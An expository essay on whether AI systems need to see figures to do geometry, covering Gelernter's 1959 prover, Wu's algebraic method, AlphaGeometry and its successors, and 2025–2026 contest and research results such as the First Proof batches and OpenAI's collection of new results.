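In 1959 Herbert Gelernter of IBM described a program that proved theorems from school geometry by working backwards. To prove that two sides are equal, it looked for a pair of triangles containing those sides and tried to prove the triangles congruent. Many of the goals this produced were false, so Gelernter gave the program a diagram of each problem, stored as the coordinates of its points, and the program dropped any goal that was false in the diagram.

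Suppose a parallelogram has corners A = (0, 0), B = (5, 0), C = (7, 3) and D = (2, 3), its diagonals cross at E, and the goal is to prove AB = CD. Three triangles have AB as a side (ABC, ABD and ABE) and three have CD (CDA, CDB and CDE), which makes nine pairs to try. Calculating the side lengths from the coordinates shows that only three of these pairs are congruent: ABC with CDA, ABD with CDB, and ABE with CDE. The diagram doesn't show which of these is easiest to prove. ABE with CDE is a poor choice, because the parallel sides give equal angles but no side already known to be equal. ABC and CDA share the side AC, which together with the equal angles proves them congruent.

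A diagram used only to discard goals can't lead to a false proof, because every step still has to follow from stated rules. But the false proof that every triangle is isosceles relied on a premise taken from the sketch. People also glance at a figure to see which triangles look congruent, but a program can use coordinates to check exact facts, such as whether two sides are equal, that people can only estimate by eye.

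### Geometry as algebra

The mathematician Wu Wen-tsun published a method in 1978 that needs no diagram at all. It turns a theorem into polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions by algebra. We can prove this way that the diagonals of a parallelogram cut each other in half:

1. Use letters for the coordinates: A = (0, 0), B = (a, 0), C = (a + b, c), D = (b, c) and E = (x, y).
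2. Write the assumptions as equations. E is on AC, so cx = (a + b)y. E is on BD, so c(x − a) = (b − a)y.
3. Write the conclusion as equations. E is the midpoint of AC if 2x = a + b and 2y = c.
4. Subtract the second assumption from the first. This gives ac = 2ay, so 2y = c unless a = 0.
5. Put 2y = c into the first assumption. This gives 2cx = c(a + b), so 2x = a + b unless c = 0.

If a or c is 0, the parallelogram collapses into a line. Someone looking at a figure would assume this hasn't happened, but the exceptions appear automatically in the algebra. Wu's method does the same for larger problems. It arranges the equations so that each introduces one new unknown, then eliminates the unknowns from the conclusion one at a time. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds apart from the exceptions.

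Because the letters stand for any numbers, the proof can't over-generalise from one figure. But equations can't express that a point lies between two others or inside a circle, because that requires an inequality. For example, the usual equation for the line that halves an angle also fits the line that halves the neighbouring angle. So the method handles exact facts but not the co-exact ones that Euclid took from his figures.

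In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested algebraic methods on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Wu's method can in principle solve all of them, but the polynomials can grow enormous, and an existing implementation solved only ten with a limit of 48 hours per problem. Gröbner bases, another way of handling systems of polynomial equations, solved four.

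### How AlphaGeometry works

Trinh and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built AlphaGeometry, which combines a deduction program with a small language model. It solves a problem in these steps:

1. A person rewrites the problem in a formal language. The language has nine kinds of statement, such as that two lengths are equal, that two lines are parallel, or that four points lie on a circle. All nine are exact.
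2. The program builds a numerical diagram by giving every point coordinates that fit the problem.
3. A deduction engine applies a fixed set of geometric rules to everything established so far, again and again, until nothing new follows.
4. If the goal is still unproved, the language model adds one auxiliary construction in a single sentence, for example a point that completes a parallelogram.
5. The engine starts again with the new point. The program follows up to 512 alternative lines of construction at once, for at most 16 rounds.

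The engine also does algebra on angles, ratios and distances. It gives each line a direction, so a statement that two angles are equal becomes an equation such as p − q = r − s, where the letters are the directions of four lines. If the lines with directions q and s are parallel, then q = s, so p = r and the other two lines are also parallel. The engine combines all such equations at once, which replaces the long chains of angle-chasing in a written solution.

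Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with a proof that in an isosceles triangle ABC with AB = AC, the angles at B and C are equal. In their example, the engine fails to find a proof on its own, so the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Since AB = AC, BD = CD, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, the two triangles are congruent, and their angles at B and C are equal.

In one step of this proof, a person would see that triangles ABD and ACD are mirror images. A program has to establish this from the numerical diagram before it can match up their angles correctly. Take A = (0, 4), B = (−3, 0), C = (3, 0) and D = (0, 0). For three points with coordinates (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃), the number (x₂ − x₁)(y₃ − y₁) − (x₃ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁) is positive if they run anticlockwise and negative if they run clockwise. It is 12 for A, B, D and −12 for A, C, D, so the two triangles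 run in opposite directions. The direction in which three points run is a co-exact fact, so the program still takes such facts from a diagram, as Euclid did, but it calculates them from coordinates.

The same kind of check blocks the false isosceles proof. The engine in *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later one of this type, adds the equation AB + BC = AC only if B lies on the segment AC. In the triangle with sides 8 and 6, the coordinates put C between A and E, so the engine would add AC + CE = AE (6 + 1 = 7) rather than the false equation in the sketch.

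Like any single figure, a numerical diagram still shows only one example of a problem. Another triangle that fits the same problem may have its points in a different order, so a proof that relies on the order may cover only some cases. Measuring angles between whole lines instead of rays removes the need to treat many of these cases separately, but not all.

#### Learning to add points

Few people have translated geometry proofs into a formal language, so Trinh and colleagues produced the training data by computer. Their software generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and ran the engine on them to derive conclusions. For each conclusion, it traced the proof back to find which points the proof had used. It recorded any of these points that weren't needed to state the conclusion as auxiliary constructions.

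For example, let H be the point where two altitudes of triangle ABC meet, and let D and E be the feet of those altitudes. The engine deduces that AH is perpendicular to BC. This statement involves only A, B, C and H, but its proof also uses D and E. A model trained on the example learns to add the feet of the altitudes in such problems.

This produced about 100 million different theorems, 9 million of them with auxiliary constructions. The language model is tiny by current standards, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 words and symbols. It learned only from these formal proofs and never received a picture.

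The isosceles triangle theorem can be proved without adding a point. If AB = AC, triangle ABC is congruent to the same triangle read in the order A, C, B, because AB = AC, AC = AB and BC = CB, so the angles at B and C are equal. Whether a proof needs a construction depends on the solver's rules, and Trinh and colleagues note that a good strategy for adding points depends on the engine.

### How many problems the programs solve

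AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 test problems taken from olympiads since 2000. Its symbolic engine solved 14 without a language model, 15 with constructions suggested by GPT-4, and 18 with hand-written rules for adding points. AlphaGeometry's small language model also works in text, so working in text does not seem to be what keeps other language models from thinking of auxiliary constructions. The small model's specialised training is a better explanation of why it helped the engine solve eleven more problems, while GPT-4 helped it solve only one more.

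AlphaGeometry 2 has a faster engine, a richer language and larger models based on Google's Gemini. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 42 of the 50 formal problems covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024, while an average gold medallist would solve about 41. Its engine alone solved 16. The full AlphaGeometry 2 system also solved 20 out of 30 of the hardest problems that experts had nominated for the contest but that were never used.

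Other teams have since built similar systems:

- TongGeometry, from *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), uses neural networks both to suggest constructions and to judge which branches of the search are promising.
- HAGeo, from Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, has no neural network.
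- GenesisGeo, from Zhu and colleagues, uses a model with 2 billion parameters that trained on figures as well as text.
- *Euclid-Omni* (2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on only 100,000 generated problems. It also solved 223 of 231 mostly easier problems.

| Method | Source of the extra points | Solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | none | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | none | 14 |
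| AlphaGeometry's engine | GPT-4 | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | hand-written rules | 18 |
| Euclid-Omni | language model | 22 |
| AlphaGeometry | small language model | 25 |
| HAGeo's engine | random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo | coincidences in the numerical diagram | 28 |
| GenesisGeo | vision-language model | 29 |
| TongGeometry | neural networks | 30 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | several language models | 30 |

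Algebra and deduction also complement each other. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues combined Wu's method, which is algebraic, with AlphaGeometry and solved 27 of the 30 problems (*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, 2024).

These scores make the programs look more capable than they are in some ways. People usually translated the problems into the formal language, and the test set includes only problems that the original language can express. AlphaGeometry's score may also be one too high. Duan and colleagues found that its proof of the first problem from the 2020 contest assumes without proof that three points are on a line, possibly because of a programming mistake.

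### Guesses and coincidences

The most surprising result in the table comes from adding points at random. Duan and colleagues' engine, which runs about twenty times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, solved 15 problems without extra points and 25 with randomly chosen ones. AlphaGeometry had also solved 25, using its trained model. So a program that can't tell which points to add can often make up for it by trying thousands of constructions and checking each one quickly.

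The language models in AlphaGeometry 2 also depend on repeated guessing. Of the 42 problems the system solved, 26 needed auxiliary constructions. It solved two of the 26 when a model gave only its most probable suggestion and nine when a model gave 32 varied suggestions. The rest took a larger search. People can't test thousands of points by hand, so they benefit more than a program does from a figure that narrows the choice.

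HAGeo chooses new points in a way that resembles noticing something in a figure. It calculates where a possible point would be and favours it if it happens to lie on other lines or circles. Take a triangle with A = (0, 4), B = (−2, 0) and C = (4, 0), whose altitudes meet at H = (0, 2). The circle through the midpoints of its sides, (1, 0), (2, 2) and (−1, 2), has its centre at (0.5, 1.5) and a squared radius of 2.5. The midpoint of AH, (0, 3), is the same distance from the centre, so it lies on the circle too, and HAGeo would mark it as a promising addition.

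Someone drawing the figure carefully might notice the same thing, but wouldn't know whether the coincidence was exact. The calculation still doesn't prove anything about other triangles, so the engine has to supply that proof.

Duan and colleagues also collected 409 problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty. HAGeo solved 92.5% of the easiest group, but only 7 of 43 problems in the second-hardest group and 2 of 22 in the hardest. Random choice did worse at every level and solved none of the hardest. The drop shows that guessing works less well on harder problems, but it isn't evidence of a gap between people and programs, because the ratings don't show how many of these problems strong contestants would solve.

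#### Whether a real picture adds anything

Before AlphaGeometry 2's language model suggests a point, it receives the facts that the engine has proved, facts that would also follow if the goal were true, and facts that hold in the numerical diagram but have not been proved. The last group might include the fact that four points appear to lie on a circle. Receiving these facts as text is the closest the system comes to looking at a figure.

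Chervonyi and colleagues also trained versions of the model that received the diagram as an image. On their own, these didn't solve more problems, but they suggested slightly different points and improved the overall result when the models shared their discoveries. The team suspects that olympiad figures are too crowded and that cutting an image into patches loses spatial detail. They conclude that diagrams are "not critical to solving geometry problems", partly because many contestants solve hard ones with complex numbers or trigonometry. But their models already had the numerical facts in words, so the experiment shows only that an image adds little when a model has an accurate list of its contents.

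Zhu and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that programs working only with symbols miss cues such as symmetry and alignment that lead people to the right construction. GenesisGeo solved 278 of Duan and colleagues' 409 problems. HAGeo, which has no neural network and takes no images as input, solved 287 with its largest number of attempts. The systems have different engines and search budgets, so we can't tell from these totals how much the figures helped, but a program clearly doesn't need figures to score this high.

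Some useful constructions can't be seen in a picture. Suppose we want to prove that the point X where two lines cross is on a certain circle. We can construct another point, X′, where one of the lines meets the circle, and prove that X′ is also on the other line. Two different lines cross only once, so X and X′ are the same point, and X is on the circle. This can be much easier, because knowing from the start that X′ is on the circle gives us equal angles to work with. In an accurate figure X and X′ coincide, so nobody would notice X′ by looking. The first AlphaGeometry couldn't handle two names for one point, and Chervonyi and colleagues added this ability because hard problems need it.

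AlphaGeometry 2 also found a proof using angles and ratios for a problem nominated for the 2009 contest. Its developers know of no earlier solutions except by calculation or contradiction. The proof adds thirteen points to the figure, including the centres of circles around nine different triangles. The developers write that most people wouldn't think of these points, so the program doesn't seem to be imitating what a person sees in the figure.

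### What the programs cannot express

AlphaGeometry's original language could express 66% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. It couldn't describe moving points, so it couldn't express a problem about the path one point follows as another moves around a circle. AlphaGeometry 2 added statements about movement and about sums of lengths and angles, which raised the figure to 88%. The remaining problems involve inequalities, solid geometry, nonlinear equations, or a variable number of points.

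The languages also express order poorly, even in problems they can state. The first problem of the 2004 contest is to prove that a certain point lies on a side of a triangle, between the two corners. The formal version requires only a proof that the three points are on one line, which leaves out the co-exact condition that the point lies between the corners.

These languages cannot express statements about loops, knots or surfaces, so they leave out topology. They also leave out Burnham's tetrahedra, which are solid. The programs' success in plane geometry is therefore no evidence for or against the hypothesis in the areas where it seems most plausible.

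General proof checkers cover more mathematics than geometry programs do, but they had trouble with school geometry because they lacked written definitions, not pictures. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, writes proofs in Lean. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Lean's main library lacked so many basic notions of plane geometry that many olympiad questions were impractical even to state, so the team used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem of the 2024 olympiad. By 2026, *MechGeo* had stated and proved dozens of olympiad geometry problems in Lean.

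### The coordinate habit of general models

General language models aren't built around a deduction engine and have often relied on calculation. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, collected 200 proof problems from school and university mathematics and rewrote the geometry problems so that a reader could reconstruct each figure from the words. They found that models made these problems easier by setting up coordinates or parametric equations, so they told the models not to use these methods, in order to test geometric reasoning.

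The ten models did worse in geometry than in algebra and number theory, as the hypothesis predicts. But Guo and colleagues had taken away the models' usual method in geometry alone, so the scores don't show how well the models could have done with it. The models also did badly on number sequences, combinatorics and probability, which have little to do with figures. The scores also depend heavily on which language model did the grading. OpenAI's o3 got 32.5% with one judge and 63.5% with another.

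Dai, Cabral and colleagues (2026), in *From Symbolic Perception to Logical Deduction*, criticize many models for still relying on "brute-force" coordinate calculation, which makes their solutions hard to read. In their example, an isosceles right triangle ABC, with its right angle at A, has A on one of two parallel lines and B on the other, and BC makes an angle of 70° with the lines. DeepSeek-R1 has to find the angle between AB and the line through B. It wrote more than 22,000 tokens (words or parts of words), set up coordinates and calculated an angle of about 65°, but then abandoned that result and guessed 20°, which was wrong.

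The model could have used a much shorter solution if it had identified the angles correctly. The three angles along the line at B add up to 180°. One is 70° and another is the triangle's 45° angle, so the remaining one is 65°. The coordinate method also gave this value, but the model didn't rely on it, perhaps because it had no simple argument to check it against.

Dai and colleagues gave the model the contents of the figure in words. Their software reads a diagram and lists which points are on a line or circle and in what order, and a second program applies theorems about angles. With this help, DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, scored 88.4% on 105 geometry problems from Chinese school examinations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.2% with the original images. The difference is too small to rank the two, but the scores show that a text-only model can do as well as a strong vision-language model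 once it has the figure's co-exact facts as sentences. This two-part design is common. *Plane Geometry Problem Solving with Multi-modal Reasoning* (Cho, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes many systems that first turn the diagram and text into a formal description or a set of vectors and then work out the solution from it.

#### Early tests with ruler and compass

Coordinates don't directly help with a task that asks for a construction. *Beyond Lines and Circles* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2024) tested models on Euclidea, a game in which the player must construct something, such as an angle bisector, with a limited set of tools. GPT-4 solved 21.2% of the levels in one attempt and 38.3% at least once in 50 attempts.

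Models often described a sensible plan in words but failed to turn it into exact steps. Dividing the planning, construction and checking among several copies of GPT-4 raised the score to 38.9% in one attempt. Supplying an image made little difference on the easier levels, where GPT-4 scored 23.9% without one and its vision version scored 24.2% with one. When shown a deliberately wrong first step, the vision version often approved it.

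Some of the mistakes came from habits of language. Given points A, B and C and asked to construct E, a model tended to construct an unnecessary point D first. General models have since become much better at olympiad mathematics, so these results are now of historical interest, but they show that a model can fail at a geometric task for reasons that aren't spatial.

### What a correct calculation leaves out

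A correct coordinate proof is a complete proof, so a model that always found one could prove the same theorems as a person with a figure. Many human contestants choose to write coordinate proofs. The hypothesis is false if it means that a program that can't see is unable to reach some conclusions in plane geometry.

The logician Alfred Tarski, in work that Mouselinos and colleagues cite, showed that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any statement in elementary geometry about a fixed number of points, lines and circles is true. The procedure covers inequalities and solid geometry, so the programs leave out those subjects because of the languages they use, not because algebra can't handle them. Such procedures can be impractically slow on large problems, and they don't cover statements about every possible loop or surface, such as the Jordan curve theorem.

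A weaker version of the hypothesis is that calculation takes more work. Wu's method ran out of time on two-thirds of the olympiad problems in its first test, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of words on a one-line question. But AlphaGeometry's engine avoids most long calculations without a picture, by reasoning about angles and ratios.

A coordinate proof may also explain less than a geometric proof, whose steps show which assumptions matter. AlphaGeometry traced its proof of the 2004 problem back to its premises, which showed that the three points would be on a line even if one point were not at the midpoint of a side, where the problem places it. This would be harder to discover from a page of polynomials. Here too, the better proof came from a program working with symbols, so the advantage comes from geometric reasoning and not from sight.

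Noticing what to prove is harder to do without seeing. The test problems all state the conclusion. AlphaGeometry and TongGeometry can produce their own conclusions, and both rediscovered well-known lemmas while generating problems, but those lemmas were mixed in with millions of other results. Somebody has to decide which properties are worth testing, as with the flat base of Burnham's solid. For plane geometry, the programs' designers decided this in advance by choosing which kinds of statement the language would contain.

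## Results in contests and research

Geometry programs need somebody to translate each problem into a formal language, and none of those languages covers topology. General language models can work on contest problems stated in ordinary language, and in 2026 they also began to settle research questions that had been open for decades. If models are much weaker at geometry and topology than at other mathematics, their contest and research results should show it.

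### A tiling problem

According to Daniel Litt's *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), internal models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned the equivalent of a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both solved five of the six problems, including one on plane geometry, and both missed Problem 6, which is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column of a 2025-by-2025 grid. The tiles must follow the grid lines and may not overlap.

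The obvious arrangement leaves the diagonal uncovered and fills each side of it with 2,024 strips, which makes 4,048 tiles. On a 4-by-4 grid the same idea takes six tiles, but five are enough. Here each letter marks a tile and each dot an uncovered square:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The four outer tiles are arranged around the central one like the sails of a windmill. On a grid with k² squares along each side, the same pattern has (k − 1)² square tiles of side k in the middle and k − 1 rectangles along each edge. For a side of 2025 squares, k is 45, so the pattern uses 1,936 + 176 = 2,112 tiles.

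It is easy to see why people call this a visual problem. Anyone who finds the windmill on a small grid can see how it continues, and a solver who never draws one may stay with the diagonal. But the other half of the solution, proving that no arrangement does better, is about lists of numbers:

1. Go down the rows of an n-by-n grid and write down the column of each uncovered square. The 4-by-4 example gives 2, 4, 1, 3.
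2. Let a be the length of the longest increasing sequence that we can pick out of this list without reordering it, and b the length of the longest decreasing one. In the example both are 2.
3. Show that the grid needs at least n + a + b − 3 tiles, which is the hard step. In the example this is 5.
4. A theorem of Paul Erdős and George Szekeres says that a × b is at least n. For n = 2025, a + b is therefore at least 90, and the grid needs at least 2,112 tiles.

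The models failed Problem 6, but only a handful of the roughly 630 contestants solved it, so this one problem can't show whether the models failed because it is visual or because it is hard. Olympiads are too small for comparing subjects, since each has six problems and usually only one or two are geometry. They are also becoming too easy for the models. Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had won gold on the latest one.

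### Ten research problems

Models have more room to fail on research problems than on contest problems. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems that contributors have solved but not published, so that no model can look up the answer. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten problems to four systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and check their work. One harness came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one from UCLA and one from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

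Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions in June 2026, with two or three referees for each solution. It passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| Field | Systems that passed |
|---|---|
| Discrete geometry | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | 0 of 4 |
| Combinatorial topology | 4 of 4 |
| Matroids and tropical geometry | 0 of 4 |
| Computability theory | 3 of 4 |
| Discrete probability | 1 of 4 |
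| Stochastic differential equations | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 2 of 3 |
| Algebraic combinatorics | 3 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | 0 of 4 |

The ETH and Aarhus system, ProofCouncil, has no result in lattice theory because of errors in OpenAI's service. On the four problems in geometry and topology, 7 of 16 attempts passed (44%), and on the other six, 10 of 23 passed (43%). With so few problems, the similarity is partly luck, and the results differed widely among the four geometry and topology problems.

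#### The Möbius band

A Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half twist and joined at its ends. It is harder to make from a shorter strip. A strip of width 1 and length √3 folds flat into an equilateral triangle of height 1. The strip's area, √3, is three times the triangle's, so the paper lies three layers thick. A slightly longer strip makes a band that doesn't touch itself. In a paper published in 2025, Richard Schwartz proved that no smooth paper band of width 1 can be as short as √3. The question had been open for almost 50 years, and Schwartz worked on it off and on for about four years.

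For First Proof, Schwartz changed the problem by making the strip out of flat triangles. Each triangle may change shape slightly, so that its edge on the strip's border gets shorter and its other two edges get longer. The systems had to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz's own proof starts by finding two straight segments across the strip that become perpendicular in the twisted band and lie in one plane, like the two strokes of a T. Comparing lengths around these segments then gives the limit.

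Three systems passed, and all three adapted Schwartz's published argument, including the idea a person might get from handling a paper band. Parts of ProofCouncil's solution followed the paper line by line and reused its labels without citing it. Schwartz had written beforehand that a correct solution unlike the published one would be wildly impressive, but no system produced one for this half of the problem.

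The other half is to construct bands only slightly longer than the limit. ProofCouncil built one from six triangles, using only words and symbols, in a way that surprised the referees. None of the solutions had a figure, although the referees thought mathematicians would need figures to follow the constructions. At least one system could therefore design a new shape in space without drawing it.

#### Maps between boxes

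Larry Guth's problem is about maps between four-dimensional boxes. Suppose a map from a box R to a box S covers S exactly once in the topological sense (degree 1), takes the boundary of R to the boundary of S, and never increases the area of a surface. Let R₁ to R₄ and S₁ to S₄ be the side lengths in increasing order. Guth showed that if R₁ is much smaller than S₁, then either R₃R₄ > kS₃S₄ or R₁R₂R₃R₄ > kS₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄, for some fixed constant k.

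The new idea in Guth's proof is to take a rectangle inside S, find the part of R that the map sends there, and study what remains of each box when these parts are removed. The remainder of S has holes in a generalised sense, and these restrict the map. Guth found the proof in about two weeks, working on it a third of the time.

No system passed, and the four failed in different ways:

- ProofCouncil made some progress beyond the existing literature and said openly that its proof was incomplete. It had some of Guth's ideas but not the most novel one.
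- The UCLA system proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.
- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem nearly identical to the one it had to prove, from a paper that doesn't contain it.
- The Princeton system relied on two false inequalities. If both boxes grow by a factor c, one side of each inequality grows by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. In Guth's second inequality, both sides grow by c⁴.

This result fits the hypothesis best of any in the batch, because the missing idea concerned the shape of what is left after a piece is removed. But nobody can draw a map between four-dimensional boxes, and Guth turned the idea into a proof using differential forms, which are algebraic tools. Inventing a reference and overlooking a mismatch of scale are not spatial mistakes. All four systems also failed the problem on von Neumann algebras, which does not involve pictures.

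#### Arcs that cross

Sucharit Sarkar's problem starts from a drawing of a word made of letters and their inverses, written along a line, with arcs above the line joining each letter to an inverse of itself. In the word a b b⁻¹ a⁻¹ c c⁻¹ a d d⁻¹ a⁻¹, the letters b, c and d each have only one possible partner. The four a-letters (a or a⁻¹) can pair up without crossing in two ways, either first with second and third with fourth, or first with fourth and second with third.

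Sarkar turns each of these pairings into a point. If the arcs instead join first with third and second with fourth, they cross once. We can cut the crossing and reconnect the loose ends in two ways, which give the two earlier pairings. The crossed drawing therefore becomes a segment between the two points. Drawings with two crossings become squares, drawings with three become cubes, and so on. For our word the whole space is a single segment, which can shrink to a point. The question was whether the space can shrink to a point for every allowed word.

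The answer is no, and all four systems found counterexamples. ProofCouncil showed that the space for its word is a sphere, and some referees thought most topologists would argue this way. This was the only one of the ten problems that the Princeton system passed. The systems therefore did best on the problem that looks most like reasoning with drawings.

It was probably also among the easiest. Sarkar wrote that the hard part was understanding the definition, and that the contributors had found their own counterexample after a few hours, most of which they spent trying to prove the opposite. A counterexample also needs only one good word, and a solver can work out that word's space by listing the drawings and their crossings, without seeing the drawings.

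#### What the labels hide

The contributors expected an advanced graduate student to be able to solve the problem in tropical geometry, and gave a strong AI system a 40–50% chance of verifying the answer. None of the AI solutions passed, and two cited papers for a crucial claim that those papers didn't support. Tropical spaces consist of flat pieces that one could sometimes draw, but the contributors' own proof works with functions on a lattice.

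A label that suggests geometry can also mislead. The lattice problem comes from work on the Neumann–Zagier conjecture, which arose in topology, but its statement is entirely about trees and whole numbers. The contributors of the computability problem called their proof "geometrically motivated", but three systems passed it.

Resemblance to published work seems to have mattered more than subject. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems did best on problems similar to results already in the literature, and that they often treated routine steps in detail but hurried over the hardest one. The selection of problems also worked against the models, because the contributors had tried all ten on several leading models before the contest and none were solved. The pass rates therefore describe problems that models had already failed to solve in a quick attempt, not typical problems in each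 field.

### The October test

First Proof repeated the exercise in October 2026 with ten new problems, in fields from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics. The human solutions were up to 12 pages long, compared with eight in the previous round. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems and a single query to GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) put ProofCouncil's June score at "six or seven", depending on how one counts the missing lattice solution.

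At least one system solved each of the ten problems, so AI systems could solve the geometry and topology problems in the batch. Among the lower-scoring entrants, MerLean, a harness from an academic team, solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, solved none. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege declined to answer five problems, which makes sense because a wrong answer could score below zero under the new rules.

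The best systems have improved since June, but it is uncertain by how much. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed.

### Counting solved problems by field

On October 6, 2026, between the two events' reports, OpenAI announced a much larger collection of new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 problems the model had tried.

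*翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, sorts part of the collection into 17 fields. Theoretical computer science has the most results, with 40, followed by combinatorics with 37 and algebraic and complex geometry with 36. Number theory has 31. The geometry count may not reflect skill at visual reasoning, because algebraic geometry studies shapes defined by polynomial equations and most of its proofs are algebra.

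Comparing fields by counts like these also requires knowing how many problems the model tried in each field and how hard they were. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking produced by language models, lists 117 problems in number theory, 73 in geometry and topology, and 57 in theoretical computer science. Number theory has about twice as many problems as computer science on this list, but fewer results in OpenAI's collection. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the model is weak at number theory, a subject in which pictures matter little.

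Some geometry is filed elsewhere. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists these among the combinatorics results:

- There is a counterexample to the periodic tiling conjecture in three dimensions, so a shape can fill space with shifted copies of itself without ever being able to do so in a repeating pattern.
- Borsuk's conjecture is false in nine dimensions. It says that any bounded set in d dimensions can be cut into d + 1 pieces of smaller diameter.
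- Five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always differ.

Given the last result, the plane needs either six or seven colours. Lower bounds of this kind can be proved by finding a finite set of points that can't be coloured with fewer colours, so no one has to picture the whole plane. Aubrey de Grey had raised the bound to five with a computer's help in 2018.

Several of the results that 机器之心 lists under geometry sound as though they need spatial insight. The model proved that every sphere of higher dimension, however its surface is curved, has infinitely many closed geodesics, which are paths that go as straight as the surface allows and return to their starting point. It also proved the existence part of Paul Koebe's 1908 conjecture, which says that any region of the plane, with holes of any shape, can be transformed without changing angles into one whose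 holes are all circles or points.

In 1939, Kurt Mahler conjectured that if you multiply the area of a convex shape symmetric about the origin by the area of its dual, the product is never smaller than it is for a square. He conjectured the same of the cube in every dimension, with volume in place of area. The dual of a shape K contains every point (y₁, y₂) with x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ ≤ 1 for all (x₁, x₂) in K. For example, the dual of the square with corners (±1, ±1) is the diamond with corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Their areas are 4 and 2, so the product is 8. A disc of radius 1 is its own dual, so its product is π², or about 9.87.

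Anyone can check examples in the plane with pencil and paper, but human mathematicians did not prove the symmetric case in three dimensions until 2020. The model proved it in all dimensions, with a proof that Lean has checked, and also settled the version for shapes without symmetry. These results go far beyond what a drawing can show, though it was Mahler who had guessed the answer.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI, or people with heavy AI help, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026, working with internal Claude models. The hypothesis belongs to number theory, so its proof is little evidence either way about geometry.

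The record also depends on which problems people give to the models. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the greatest successes until August had come on questions posed by Erdős, who worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics. A collection of his problems is online, and they are clearly stated and easy to give to a model. Topology has no equally famous list of short questions, so a shortage of results there could reflect what people tried. The article also reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some of these had been solved years earlier.

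### Points at distance 1

The most famous of the Erdős problems resolved with AI sounds very geometric, since it asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives it as an example of a significant contribution that AI made on its own.

In a square grid of points with neighbours 1 apart, each point away from the edge has four partners at distance 1. If the grid is shrunk so that the old distance √65 becomes 1, each point far enough from the edge has 16 partners, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Counted in grid steps, they lie at (±1, ±8), (±8, ±1), (±4, ±7) and (±7, ±4). Using √1105 instead gives 32 partners, because 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 is a sum of two squares in four ways. The number of partners depends on how a whole number factorises, which nobody would see by looking at the grid.

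Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does substantially better than grids of this kind. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. The disproof shows that a model can solve a famous question about points in the plane, but it is much weaker evidence about diagrammatic reasoning, since even the best human construction had come from arithmetic. The same caution applies to any count that classifies a problem as geometry because of how it is stated.

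### What mathematicians say

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in combinatorics, asks whether models are especially good at finding counterexamples. He notes that nearly all the most famous problems they had solved by then were settled by a counterexample, including the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a map given by polynomials can be reversed.

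If Gowers's pattern had held, it might have explained a gap, because much of topology consists of theorems about all spaces of some kind, which no counterexample can prove. But Gowers pointed out that it is hard to define which proofs count as finding an example. For instance, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this says that some number N exists beyond which there are no exceptions, so one could describe the proof as "finding" N, although all the difficulty is in proving the result for the numbers after it.

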